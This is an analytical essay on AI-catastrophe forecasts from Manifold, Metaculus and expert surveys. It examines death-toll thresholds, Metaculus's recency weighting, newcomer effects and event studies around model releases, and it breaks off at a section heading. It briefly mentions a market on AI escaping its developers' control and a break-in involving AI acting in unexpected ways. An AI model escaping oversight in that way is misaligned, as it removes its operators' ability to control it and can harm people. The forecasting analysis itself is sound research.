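The prices for 2040 are at least in a possible order, with higher death tolls priced lower. On average, each tenfold increase in deaths cuts the price by a little under a third. The series' creator expected a gradual decline, as with epidemics and wars. The price falls from 36% for at least 10,000 deaths to 7% for at least a billion, which implies that about four-fifths of the disasters that kill at least 10,000 people would kill fewer than a billion. These prices would be nearly equal if traders expected AI to kill either almost nobody or everybody.

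The market's implied probability of a billion deaths is also close to Metaculus's forecast at the time. The Ragnarök chain implied a 13.2% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, and forecasters expected about half of that risk to fall before late 2036, so the implied chance by then was roughly 6.6%. With so few traders in the market, the similarity could be a coincidence.

### What counts as AI killing a million people

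Another Manifold market is on whether an AI disaster will cause a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030. It stood at 32% in early 2025, and again no later figure is available. Traders put the chance of a disaster with a million deaths or $1 trillion in damage before 2070 at 44%.

The 32% includes financial damage and human misuse of AI, so it is not directly comparable with the 25% for a million deaths before 2040. The series of death-toll markets counts only deaths, and the AI must have acted maliciously, recklessly or with poor judgement. Manifold's *Before what year will a Rogue Artificial Intelligence cause* is narrower still, because it also requires that the operators couldn't reasonably have predicted the AI's actions. In February 2026, its eight traders gave a 3% chance of a million deaths by 2030.

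The largest gap in these rules concerns engineered diseases. A trader in the death-toll series asked whether a pandemic would count if a laboratory had used AI to design the virus, and the creator hadn't decided. Yudkowsky suggested on Manifold that a pandemic built with AI would be the most likely way for AI to kill half a billion people while leaving Manifold running. Prices for the highest death tolls therefore partly reflect traders' guesses about how the creator would rule.

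Markets that estimate an average toll can also mislead, because a small chance of an extreme toll can raise the average sharply. In December 2025, Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage* displayed an expected toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion within a three-day period by 2027, because its three traders gave the top band a 5% chance. They put 64% on the lowest band, which ends at 100 deaths or $100 million.

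### Two expert surveys with different answers

The million-death market's thresholds are nearly the same as those in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study that defined a catastrophic outcome as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. In the study, 272 experts rated 24 AI risks over three rounds in late 2025. They gave 18 of the risks a more than 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome between 2025 and 2030. The highest chance, 21.5%, was for AI with dangerous capabilities, according to Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026).

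If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophic outcome would be at least

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%

If the risk categories all described the same few events, their combined probability could be as low as 21.5%. The categories clearly overlap, since dangerous capabilities include weapons development and cyberattacks, which also have their own category. Manifold's 32% falls within this wide range, so the study can't show whether the market's forecast was too high or too low.

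The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports results from Wave 9 of the institute's expert panel, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the general public. These figures come from one survey, so they don't show how forecasts changed over time.

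If such an event happens, both experts and superforecasters gave a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. For experts, that implies

0.62 × 0.25 = 16% by 2031

This is lower than the 21.5% that the other experts gave to just one risk by 2030, even though 50 deaths would have been enough. Including intangible harm may explain part of the gap, because false information and concentrated power could do great damage without killing anyone. Rating risks one at a time may also produce higher numbers.

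The 16% is much further below Metaculus's 80% for a malfunction before 2032. Much of that difference could come from the damage threshold, which is $1 billion on Metaculus and $100 billion in the survey. But Manifold's 78% is for 100 deaths before 2040, with no monetary threshold. The institute's experts gave even odds that the event, if it happened, would come by 2035, which implies a 31% chance by then. Five more years would probably not raise that to 78%. Manifold's traders seem to have expected deadly accidents sooner than the experts did, or to have been more willing to blame AI for them.

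The panel also forecast the chance that AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, under two scenarios for AI progress by 2030. AI remains a capable assistant in the slow scenario and matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work in the rapid one.

| Median expert's forecast | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
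| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In June 2026 the Ragnarök chain implied a probability of 8.8%, close to the experts' 10% for rapid progress. Someone who accepted both expert figures, and thought the two scenarios they cover were the only possible ones, would need to be 85% sure of rapid progress to reach 8.8%.

Metaculus users and the experts gave similar estimates of the risk of an AI catastrophe, but Metaculus users saw much more risk from other causes. They put the risk from all causes at 35%, more than twice the experts' 15% under rapid AI progress. They attributed only 25% of catastrophic risk to AI, while the median expert attributed about 67% to it under rapid progress and roughly 30% under slow progress.

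### More accidents, fewer near-extinctions

Between early 2025 and October 2025, the odds of smaller disasters held steady or rose while the odds of near-extinction fell:

| Forecast | Early 2025 | October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Malfunction with 100 deaths or $1 billion, before 2032 | 75% to 80% | 80% |
| Malfunction with 1,000 deaths or $200 billion, before 2032 | 25% | 40% |
| Manifold incident with 100 deaths or $1 billion, by the end of 2030 | 71% | 71% |
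| Near-extinction through AI by 2100, implied by the chain | 6.6% | 2.8% |

The fall in the last row is much better supported than any rise in the others. The one large increase depends on forecasts from 41 people, so it is safer to say that expectations of accidents didn't fall as the fear of near-extinction did.

Both views are compatible because accidents become more likely as companies put AI in charge of more things, even if the technology becomes no more capable of killing everyone. The institute's panel most often expected harm from errors in critical infrastructure and from cyberattacks, and both risks depend heavily on how widely people use AI.

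Accidents might even make near-extinction less likely. Some of the panel's forecasters expected warning events to lead to protective rules before AI could kill a tenth of humanity. That requires a gap between the first deadly accidents and the worst disaster. In April 2026, a Manifold market implied that if AI ever killed a billion people, there was an 87% chance this gap would exceed a year. Only five people had traded, and they were unlikely to be paid if AI did kill that many people.

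The pattern could also come from differences in who answered each question, since questions about malfunctions may attract more engineers who worry about unreliable software. User-level data could show whether the same people raised one forecast and lowered the other.

The few readings from 2026 come from a different Manifold market, on whether an AI that escapes its developers' control will cause more than $100 million in damage that year. The price was 22% in April, according to Manifold's *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, and 25% in May, according to Manifold's later copy of the same market. The price rose even though less of the year remained, but the market had only 23 traders in April and 26 in May. The Hugging Face break-in two months later involved AI acting in ways its developers hadn't expected, so a reaction might appear in the two malfunction questions on Metaculus.

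## Testing whether new forecasters moved the number

The crowd's forecast on the severity question, the last in the Ragnarök chain, fell from 68% in October 2024 to 26% a year later, while the number of people who had answered rose from 226 to 299. The 73 newcomers could have caused the whole fall even if nobody in the original group changed their answer. A few dozen people in the original group could also have caused it by revising their forecasts, and only in that case would the fall mean that forecasters changed their minds.

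### How Metaculus weights forecasts

Metaculus keeps only the latest forecast from each person and numbers these from oldest to newest. The nth forecast gets a weight of

w(n) ∝ e^√n

where e is about 2.718 and ∝ means "in proportion to". The community prediction is the weighted median, the answer with half of the total weight on each side. Metaculus wants it to respond to big changes in opinion while staying fairly insensitive to outliers.

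Neighbouring forecasts have almost equal weights, but the differences add up over a long list. With 299 forecasters, the newest forecast weighs about 12 million times as much as the oldest. The newest k of N forecasts hold a share of the total weight equal to roughly

1 − [(√(N − k) − 1) / (√N − 1)] × e^(√(N − k) − √N)

For the severity question in October 2025, if all 299 forecasts were still standing, this gives:

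| Newest forecasts | Share of the weight |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 10 | 27% |
| 23 | 51% |
| 73 | 91% |
| 150 | 99.6% |

The 23 people with the newest forecasts can therefore outvote the other 276. If all 23 answer 26% or less, the community prediction is at most 26%, whatever the others answer. In October 2024, the newest 20 of the 226 forecasts also held a majority of the weight, so the earlier reading of 68% may never have been the typical view of the whole group.

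In *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best*, a Metaculus employee explains that a forecast loses weight as other people forecast after it, regardless of how much time passes. A forecast can therefore lose most of its influence within a week on a busy question but keep nearly all of it for years on a quiet one.

Automatic withdrawal, by contrast, depends on time. By default, a forecast now expires after 10% of the question's lifetime unless the forecaster updates or re-enters it. Users get an email reminder and can change the percentage in their settings. For a question that runs from 2019 to 2100, 10% is about eight years, so even forecasts from the opening weeks would last until 2027. At a setting of 1%, a forecast would expire after about ten months. Expiry therefore probably didn't cause the fall in the severity answer during 2025, unless many users had chosen a much shorter period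 or Metaculus treated forecasts made before the rule differently.

Metaculus users can also reaffirm a forecast, which means re-entering it without changing it. According to Metaculus' *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions*, this makes a new prediction at the old value, so it moves to the newest position and regains its full weight. Users can sort their forecasts by age to find the ones that need attention, and someone doing so may well reaffirm several in one sitting. In *Christian's Shortform*, Christian announced another tool that helps users find the community predictions that have shifted the most. This could draw more people to a question just after its forecast has moved.

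### Splitting a change into its parts

Suppose four people have answered a question. From oldest to newest, Dana says 10%, Eli 40%, Farah 70% and Gus 80%. Their weights are 2.7, 4.1, 5.7 and 7.4, and the weighted median is 70%. Then three things happen:

| Event | New median | Change | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gus lowers his answer from 80% to 50% | 50% | −20 points | Revision |
| Dana reaffirms her 10% | 40% | −10 points | Weighting |
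| Hana joins with 20% | 20% | −20 points | Arrival |

The crowd median has dropped by 50 points. Gus is the only forecaster who changed his mind, and he accounts for 20 of those points. Dana has believed 10% all along, but when she reaffirmed her forecast, its weight went from the smallest to the largest, which lowered the median. In a crowd of hundreds, one reaffirmation has a much smaller effect, but many on the same day could matter.

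A researcher with a full list of forecasts can do the same for a real question by replaying the events in order and recalculating the median after each one. Most revisions take two steps because a revised forecast also moves to the newest position, which Gus's already held. The researcher first re-enters the old answer as the newest forecast and counts any change in the median as weighting, then enters the new answer and counts the remaining change as revision. Changes caused by withdrawals need a separate category.

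This method makes the parts add up exactly to the total. Comparing only the start and end of a period doesn't guarantee that, because one person's effect on a median depends on what everyone else forecasts.

### What 73 newcomers could have done

The simplest version of the test leaves out the weights. The median of 299 answers is the 150th from the bottom. If all 73 newcomers were below 26% and nobody else moved, the median could fall to 26% only if at least 77 of the original 226 (34%) were already at or below that figure. That is quite believable, given how much people disagree on this question. In early 2025, a quarter of the weighted answers were at 15% or below.

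With equal weights, newcomers alone could explain the fall only if at least 38 of the 73, more than half, answered 26% or lower. At most 112 of the original group could have been at or below 26% when their median was 68%. The minimum of 38 assumes almost nobody in the original group was between 26% and 68%, so realistically it would have taken a large majority of newcomers. It is harder to believe that all 73 answered below 26%, though the test doesn't strictly require it.

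Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which makes it much easier for newcomers to move the community prediction. If they made the latest 73 forecasts, they held about 91% of the weight, and the community prediction was close to their own median. To put it at or below 26%, between 45% and 55% of their weight would have had to be at or below that figure, depending on the original group's answers. The newcomers could therefore have been ordinary forecasters whose answers were split around 26%.

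But the latest 73 forecasts may not have come from the 73 newcomers, because a forecast moves to the newest position when someone revises it. Suppose 30 of the original forecasters, about one in eight, revised their forecasts after the last newcomer had joined. Those 30 would hold 61% of the weight and the 73 newcomers only 36%. If all 30 had lowered their forecasts to 26% or less, they would have brought the community prediction down to that level by themselves.

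Repeat forecasts can outnumber first ones. In the exchange-rate series that Lehmann studied, 61 people made 2,453 predictions in six months, an average of 144 per question. Even if all 61 had answered every question, well over half of the predictions would have been repeats. That series offered small cash prizes and finished within the year, so its forecasters had far more reason to come back than people who have answered a question about 2100. Still, the latest forecasts on any question may come from people who had already answered it.

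### Smaller steps in the record

Shorter periods make the test sharper, because fewer people joined in each. The table shows how much weight the newcomers in each period could have had at its end, if nobody else forecast after them:

| Period | Newcomers | Their maximum weight | Severity median |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to late December 2024 | 4 | 13% | 68% to 57% |
| Late December 2024 to mid-October 2025 | 69 | 90% | 57% to 26% |
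| Mid-October to late October 2025 | 5 | 14% | 26% to 30% |
| Late October 2025 to June 2026 | 25 | 52% | 30% to 30% |

The mean is more useful than the median for testing the first period. It fell from 60% to 55.5% while only four people joined. If the mean counts everyone equally, four newcomers who all entered the minimum of 0.1% would have lowered it only to 59%, so some earlier forecasters must have cut their answers or withdrawn. But if Metaculus weights the mean as it weights the median, four newcomers with an average answer of about 26% could have caused the whole fall. We would need to know which mean the site displays to tell whether at least part of this early drop came from existing forecasters.

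The five people who joined during October 2025 could have caused that month's rise. If they all gave high answers and made the most recent forecasts, the median would have moved to what had been the 58th percentile of the weighted answers. The answers were spread so widely that this shift could easily be four points. With equal weights, the same five people would have moved the median only to the 51st percentile.

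Twenty-five forecasters joined in the last period, which could have given them a majority of the weight, but the forecast ended at 30%, where it had started. This is a reason not to attribute every change in the forecast to newcomers. Either the newcomers' views were spread much like those of existing forecasters, or revisions canceled out their effect. The first seems more likely, since a copy from partway through the period, with 309 forecasters, also shows 30%.

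### A forecast that hardly moved

A crowd forecast can also stay still for reasons mostly unrelated to opinion. The forecast for Metaculus question 2805, *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century, when will it* (2019), moved by only four months between December 2024 and August 2025. That shift is tiny compared with the middle half of the forecast, which ran from July 2029 to January 2051.

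The unchanged expected date may be weak evidence that a year of new AI agents had no effect on forecasters' views. Only three people joined the 161 who had already answered, while the severity question's crowd grew by about a third between October 2024 and October 2025. Those three could have had at most 12% of the weight. Unless many of the earlier forecasters returned to update their forecasts, the August number mostly reflected the same forecasts as the December number.

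The weighting rule doesn't correct this. If nobody had answered after 2022, the last answer from that year would still have had the highest weight in 2025. The default expiry won't remove the oldest forecasts on this question until mid-2027.

Two copies of the Metaculus question show different dates, April 2036 and October 2036, but both list 164 forecasters and 17 comments. A newcomer could have caused the difference only if someone else had also dropped out of the count. More likely, somebody revised, reaffirmed or withdrew a forecast. This is one of the few movements in the record that new forecasters probably didn't cause, but it is too small to be evidence about fear of AI.

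A flat forecast is better evidence of steady opinion when many people forecast during the period. On a question with 164 forecasters, the 16 who forecast most recently have about half of the weight. If fewer than 16 people forecast between two readings, most of the second reading comes from forecasts already included in the first.

### Where newcomers came from

The best sign of growth in the months after ChatGPT's release is that the pace of forecasting in the Ragnarök series roughly doubled between June 2022 and September 2023. That increase includes forecasts from both new and returning users. Lehmann counted thousands of active users across the whole site by 2025.

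The clearest figure for an inflow of people comes from early 2025, when Metaculus reported that its contest with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had drawn more than 3,000 forecasters, twice as many as the year before. About 2% of them would have been enough to account for every newcomer to the severity question. The answer to that question fell by half or more in the months after the contest began, and Alexander's readers could have contributed to the fall. He has written about AI risk for years, so they probably know the arguments for it better than most people do. That might lead them to give higher answers, but they don't necessarily accept the arguments.

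Other people found Metaculus in different ways. Metaculus mentions coverage in the Spanish newspaper El País and in Brazilian papers, which reported on a tournament about Brazil. A $25,000 competition with the investment firm Bridgewater had led to job offers for top performers in its first run. Someone who joins hoping for a finance job may have quite different views on extinction from someone who follows an AI blog, and either might end up answering the Ragnarök questions.

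Growth on the site is also a poor guide to growth on any one question. Between October 2024 and October 2025, the number of forecasters rose by 19% on the question about a global catastrophe from any cause and doubled on the much newer question about extinction five years after AGI. A researcher therefore needs the count for each question.

Newcomers may forecast differently from regulars even when they hold similar opinions. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* reports weak evidence from another site, PredictionBook, that people improve as they make more predictions, though other factors could explain it. The Metaculus employee found that removing the 5 to 30 forecasters with the lowest reputation scores from each question made the community prediction slightly less accurate on average. New users start with a low score, so the filter may have removed mostly newcomers,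 whose answers may have contained useful information.

Those reputation scores also limited newcomers' influence on the forecast for an AI catastrophe, which doubled between June 2022 and September 2023. That series uses the Metaculus Prediction, which weights forecasters by track record, and someone who joined after ChatGPT had no record yet and started slightly below average. Newcomers could still have moved the result, but less than they could have moved the community prediction. A change in who was forecasting is therefore a weaker explanation for the 2022–2023 doubling than for the 2025 fall in severity. Experienced Metaculus users who answered the series for the first time would be an exception, because they brought their records with them.

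### Studies of movement

A commenter on Tamay's 2021 post warned against reading much into differences between related questions, because different users forecast on each. The same warning applies to comparing forecasts on one question at two dates.

Published research on Metaculus mostly measures how far the crowd's number moves, without separating the causes. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* finds a correlation of 0.262 between total movement and error, so forecasts tended to be less accurate on questions where the number moved more. The paper describes this movement as updating, but the number could also move a lot because later forecasters disagreed with earlier ones, even if nobody changed their own forecast.

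Hassoun, Powell and Mackay (2024), in *Kairosis*, come closer to what is needed. Their method estimates when the distribution of forecasts last changed, then gives the most weight to forecasts made since. They report that it outperforms standard ways of combining forecasts and works well across different questions and groups of forecasters. It could help date the break in the severity answer but couldn't explain it, because the distribution changes in the same way whether newcomers give low answers or regulars lower theirs.

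### Data that would settle the matter

Researchers could answer much of this question with the public download, because it pairs each median with a count of contributors. If the download has an entry for every event when thinning is switched off, a rise of one in the count means somebody joined, no change means somebody revised or reaffirmed a forecast, and a fall means somebody withdrew. Adding up the changes in the median for each type of event would show how much of the fall in the median happened as new forecasters joined. The same could be done for the weeks around the releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

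This method counts a person who withdraws and later returns as a newcomer, and it could miss some events when several fall in one entry. It also can't tell a revised forecast from a reaffirmed one. The data feed that christian described counts forecasters and forecasts separately, which at least gives the total number of repeat forecasts.

A researcher can isolate the effect of the weighting formula by comparing the community prediction with an unweighted median of the same forecasts. MetaculR, an R package, was built to return both. If the weighted severity answer fell by 42 points and the unweighted one by only 10, most of the 42-point drop would reflect the views of recent forecasters, whether new or returning.

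Fully testing whether new forecasters moved the community prediction requires one row for every forecast, with an anonymous user number, the prediction, and its start and end times. Metaculus has published its website's code, which a researcher could use to rebuild the community prediction from those rows. The rebuilt numbers should match the stored history before anyone relies on the rest of the analysis.

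The employee's study recalculated the community prediction for part of the crowd, dividing people by reputation. The same method could test whether newcomers moved the severity forecast, by separating people who had answered by October 2024 from those who came later. If the earlier group's median also fell from 68% to about 26%, newcomers weren't needed to explain the change, but if it stayed near 68%, the fall depended on them.

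Even that comparison would give extra weight to members of the first group who came back, and they may not be typical. Someone who no longer believes their forecast of 90% has more reason to return and change it than someone who still does. The most direct check is to list everyone who forecast both before and after October 2024, compare each person's two answers, and report how many of the original 226 never returned. Those who never returned may also have changed their minds, but Metaculus has no data that would show this.

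## Testing whether capability news moved the number

The release of a more capable AI model gives forecasters an obvious reason to change their answers. Economists use event studies to test whether an event had this kind of effect. They choose the event's date before looking at the data, measure the change from just before it to just after, and work out how unusual that change is.

Ordinary weeks provide one comparison. If a forecast rises two points around a release but moves at least that much in every third fortnight of the year, there is no reason to credit the release. A control question, which the news shouldn't affect, provides another. If forecasts of nuclear war rise as much as forecasts of AI catastrophe, the cause is probably something other than AI. The estimate is then

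effect of the news = change in log odds (AI) − change in log odds (control)

where log odds are the logarithm of the odds. They treat a rise from 3% to 6% as roughly equal to one from 6% to 12%.

Andrews and Farboodi (2026), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, used this approach on US government bonds. Their events are 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each calendar year as the real releases, to find out how bond yields behave by chance. In a second test, they kept the real dates and shifted the bond data forwards or backwards by up to 199 trading days, which allows for one company's release prompting another's. Both tests would work equally well on a downloaded Metaculus history.

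The measurement window has to start before news of a release leaks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to OpenAI's GPT-4.5 seven days before the public did. The window also has to last long enough for forecasters to respond, and Andrews and Farboodi expect Metaculus forecasters to react more slowly than bond traders. They measure Metaculus forecasts from 15 days before a release to 15 days after. On the Ragnarök question about AI's share of catastrophic risk, about one new person a week answered between October 2025 and June 2026, so a month-long window would include four or five new forecasters, plus any earlier forecasters who returned.

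Weeks with no release nearby have also become scarce. Sixteen of the 30 release dates are in 2025, and 287 of that year's 365 days fall within 15 days of one of them. A comparison week chosen at random from 2025 will therefore usually be close to a release.

### What the surviving readings allow

| Event | Readings of the chain on either side | What can be tested |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, May 2020 | None before; February 2021 after | Nothing |
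| ChatGPT, November 2022 | June 2022 and September 2023 | The combined effect of ChatGPT, GPT-4 and the open letters |
| GPT-4, March 2023 | The same two | The same combined effect |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | None shortly before; mid-September and October after | The following month only |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Mid-2025 and about 11 August | GPT-5 together with at least one other release |
| Agents, November 2025 onwards | Late October 2025 and June 2026 | All releases in those months together |

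Testing whether GPT-3 moved the forecast requires the downloaded history. The forecast odds of an AI catastrophe had already doubled or halved in the six months before March 2020, so even a large change after GPT-3 might have been normal for this question.

For ChatGPT and GPT-4, Tamay's tables at least supply controls from the same dates. They show how the odds of a catastrophe from each cause changed over the period that contains both releases and over the one before it:

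| Cause of the catastrophe | February 2021 to June 2022 | June 2022 to September 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| AI | × 0.76 | × 2.08 |
| Nuclear war | × 0.44 | × 1.55 |
| Biotechnology | × 0.52 | × 0.68 |
| AI relative to nuclear war | × 1.7 | × 1.3 |
| AI relative to biotechnology | × 1.5 | × 3.0 |

The forecast for AI fell before ChatGPT, but the forecasts for the two controls, biotechnology and nuclear war, fell much further, so AI was already rising relative to both. After ChatGPT, it rose much faster than before relative to biotechnology, but more slowly relative to nuclear war.

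Nuclear war and biotechnology are both imperfect controls. Russia's invasion of Ukraine produced news that could have moved the nuclear war forecasts. AI progress could affect the biotechnology forecasts, because a more capable model might help someone design a pathogen. Forecasters who give AI a larger share of the risk may also give biotechnology a smaller one. A separate question about something like asteroid impacts would be a better control.

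The near-extinction forecasts are a little more convincing, because the forecast for AI more than doubled from June 2022 to September 2023 while the two controls, nuclear war and biotechnology, stayed at 0.06% and 0.07%.

The o1-preview comparison lacks a reading from before the release. The page that shows AI's share at 35% includes headlines from the day after the release, so that figure may already reflect quick reactions. The severity answer rose three points over the next month, but that is not unusual, since it also rose four points in under three weeks in October 2025, between two release dates on Andrews and Farboodi's list.

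Around the release of GPT-5, the severity answer fell from 25% to 22%, and the forecast for a catastrophe from any cause stayed at 35%. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.1 two days before GPT-5, and the mid-2025 reading may also predate Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July. From late October 2025 to June 2026, a period of frequent agent releases, the severity answer began and ended at 30%, while AI's share fell from 27% to 25%. Readings this far apart would miss a rise that faded within weeks, but they show no lasting increase in the forecast danger after those releases.

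### Forecasts of when AGI will arrive

Metaculus users clearly responded to AI progress in their forecasts on another question, which asks when the first general AI system will be publicly known. If they had never responded to AI progress at all, a null result on the danger questions would mean little. To qualify as general, a single system has to show general robotic abilities, do well on a set of knowledge tests and pass an adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to identify it as a machine.

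*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review, puts the Metaculus median at about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. Language models drafted most of the review and researchers checked it, so the 2070 figure is worth confirming in the download. The median clearly moved earlier, though, and so did the forecasts of AI researchers. Their median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved from 2060 in a 2022 survey to 2047 in a 2023 survey.

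Plots of the Metaculus forecast show the expected date drifting later through 2021, then moving sharply earlier from around the start of 2022. ChatGPT came out most of a year after that, so it is hard to credit it with the turn. The data are too noisy to date the turn to a particular month. Several striking models, including Google's PaLM and DeepMind's Gato, appeared in the following months. They might explain why the date kept moving earlier, but not a turn as early as December 2021.

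These plots also show why dates should be chosen beforehand. A straight line fitted to the whole history has the forecast date moving 5.5 years earlier per year and projects AGI for 9 October 2025. A line fitted from 2022 onward has it moving 16 years earlier per year and projects AGI for 31 October 2023. Both dates passed with the question still open.

The forecast risk of an AI catastrophe didn't follow the forecast AGI date at first. In June 2022, several months after the AGI date changed direction, the Metaculus Prediction for an AI catastrophe was the lowest of its three surviving readings. AI made up a larger share of the forecast risk from all causes by then, but not by enough to offset the fall in the total.

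Individual releases didn't reliably bring the forecast AGI date forward either. The median moved earlier around 17 of the 30 release dates that Andrews and Farboodi studied, and later around the other 13. Thirty coin tosses would give 17 or more heads about 29% of the time, though the releases aren't independent like coin tosses because the windows around them overlap. Andrews and Farboodi used the forecast to sort releases into good and bad news, and checked whether its revisions were correlated with changes in bond yields. They also found suggestive evidence that even the 13 "bad" releases raised forecasts on other questions, such as whether human-level AI will exist before 2040.

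A new model should move a forecast only if it is better or worse than people expected. The arrival of GPT-4 surprised few forecasters. On Metaculus' *When will GPT-4 be announced?* (2022), the final median was 18 March 2023 and the middle half of the forecast ran from 13 to 29 March. OpenAI announced it on 14 March. That median may have formed only days earlier, and forecasters could predict the date without knowing how good the model would be. Still, some of GPT-4's effect could have come before the announcement, and a window that opened on 13 March would miss it.

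Bond yields are an outside check on whether capability news made people fear extinction. In standard theory, investors who doubt they will be alive in thirty years have less reason to save, so interest rates should rise. Long-term yields fell instead, mostly around the 17 releases that brought the AGI forecast forward. In the simplest version of Andrews and Farboodi's model, the average release would have cut the yearly chance of an extreme outcome, either extinction or a world without scarcity, by 0.098 percentage points. Thirty such cuts would lower that yearly chance by nearly three points, which is hard to believe. Andrews and Farboodi discuss several other explanations for the fall in yields, such as AI profits going to wealthy households that buy safe bonds. The yields don't support the idea that new models frightened investors, but they don't show that investors felt safer either.

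### Why the danger forecasts moved less

The risk questions run to 2100, so even an AGI that arrived in 2070 would leave thirty years for a catastrophe. A 37-year shift in the forecast AGI date could therefore move the forecast risk by only a few percentage points. The table shows an estimate of how much the earlier dates should have moved it. The risk for each arrival date comes from late-2025 answers on Metaculus. The 2020 distribution of arrival dates is invented, with a median near 2070, and the 2026 distribution roughly follows the June forecast on Metaculus, whose middle half ran from March 2029 to June 2041.

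| AGI arrives in | Existential risk if it does | Chance of arrival, as seen in 2020 | Chance of arrival, as seen in June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025–2029 | 50% | 5% | 30% |
| 2030–2039 | 28% | 10% | 40% |
| 2040–2059 | 16% | 25% | 15% |
| 2060–2099 | 15% | 30% | 10% |
| Later or never | Not counted | 30% | 5% |
| **Overall risk** | | **13.8%** | **30.1%** |

On these assumptions, earlier dates alone would make the risk about 2.2 times as high. The chain's implied probability of an AI catastrophe rose by a factor of 2.1, from 5.3% in early 2021 to 11.1% in October 2024. The match is partly luck, since existential risk isn't the same as a catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity, but it suggests that the danger forecast rose about as much as it should have until late 2024. It is unclear why the forecast then fell, from 11.1% to 8.8% for a catastrophe and from 7.5% to 2.6% for near-extinction.

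One possible explanation is that a model that writes better code may show that AGI is closer without showing that people would lose control of it. The AGI forecast on Metaculus moved later during 2025, so slower expected progress could explain some of the fall in the danger forecasts. It can't easily explain the whole fall, because the median AGI date was still 2033 in early 2026. Several well-known forecasters also moved their AGI dates earlier between January and April 2026, but the danger forecasts hadn't recovered by June.

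Another possible explanation is that people expected safety work and regulation to offset the danger. *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk (FRI)* provides some direct evidence for this. It describes a Forecasting Research Institute project that brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The median forecast of an existential catastrophe through AI by 2100 fell from 25% to 20% in the concerned group and rose from 0.10% to 0.12% among the sceptics. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them cited the attention AI risk had received from policymakers and the public since GPT-4. So the same release can raise one person's forecast and lower another's, and a crowd median shows only the net result. Three people are too few to say how common this was, and Metaculus users' fear of AI had risen by September 2023.

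The most mundane explanation is that few people went back to the danger questions. By June 2026 the AGI question had 654 comments, while the question about AI's share had 45. In a comment under Tamay's table, Linch suspected that some users were flippant about getting long-range questions right. If so, forecasters could change their minds after a model's release without updating their recorded forecasts.

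User-level data could separate these explanations if a researcher looked at everyone who entered forecasts on both the AGI date and the Ragnarök questions in the same week. If those who brought AGI forward also raised their danger forecasts, neglect would be the likely reason that the crowd's number stayed still. If they left their danger forecasts unchanged, either the news changed only their view of when AGI would arrive, or something else, such as confidence in regulation, offset the added danger. Their forecasts of the risk from AGI arriving at a given date would help distinguish these two cases, because confidence in regulation should lower them.

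### A test of rational revision

In a 2023 essay, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith described the pattern behind many claims about GPT-4. A new model comes out, people try it, and many who hadn't worried about AI become much more worried. That makes sense if the model is better than they expected, or if they learn something else, such as that experts are quitting their jobs over the danger. But people who fully expected a model that good should already have been worried.

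Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a test that uses only the forecasts, not the news behind them. Movement is the sum of the squared changes in a probability p. Uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is highest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For someone who revises rationally, expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty, so people who change their minds a lot should, on average, end up correspondingly more certain.

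Their 2019 working paper illustrates the rule with two tosses of a fair coin. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, so uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75, or 0.1875. If the first toss is tails, the chance drops to 0% and movement is 0.0625. If it is heads, the chance rises to 50%, and the second toss then moves it to 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.3125. The two cases are equally likely, so the average movement is 0.1875, the same as the uncertainty at the start.

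The rule holds even if an observer sees the forecast only on some dates, so the gaps between archived pages don't invalidate it. For the severity question, six readings from October 2024 to June 2026 are 68%, 57%, 45%, 50%, 26% and 30%:

Movement: 0.11² + 0.12² + 0.05² + 0.24² + 0.04² = 0.088

Fall in uncertainty: 0.68 × 0.32 − 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.008

The forecast moved a lot but ended almost as uncertain as it began. Its movement was more than ten times the fall in its uncertainty.

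The 45% figure probably belongs in 2025 and may be later than the 50%. It comes from a copy of Tamay's page dated 30 December 2024, which lists 241 forecasters. Another copy from around 24 December lists only 230, and eleven people are unlikely to have joined such a quiet question in six days. Swapping the order of the two figures reduces the movement to 0.057, which is still about seven times the fall in uncertainty.

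For the implied probability of near-extinction through AI, the readings over the same period are 7.5%, 6.6%, 2.2%, 2.3%, 2.8% and 2.6%:

Movement: 0.009² + 0.044² + 0.001² + 0.005² + 0.002² = 0.002

Fall in uncertainty: 0.075 × 0.925 − 0.026 × 0.974 = 0.044

There is no excess movement here. The movement is far smaller than the fall in uncertainty, which is normal when a small probability shrinks. If a 7.5% forecast will move either to 2.6% or, after something alarming, to 50%, the alarming case must have a chance of about 10% for the average to stay at 7.5%. About nine times in ten, the forecast drifts down with very little movement. The rare jump to 50% is large enough to make average movement equal the average fall in uncertainty across all cases.

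The result also depends on where the path begins. Adding the 2.7% forecast from early 2021 raises the movement to about 0.004 and cuts the fall in uncertainty to about 0.001, because the forecast rose and then returned to where it started.

### Why only one of the two should obey the rule

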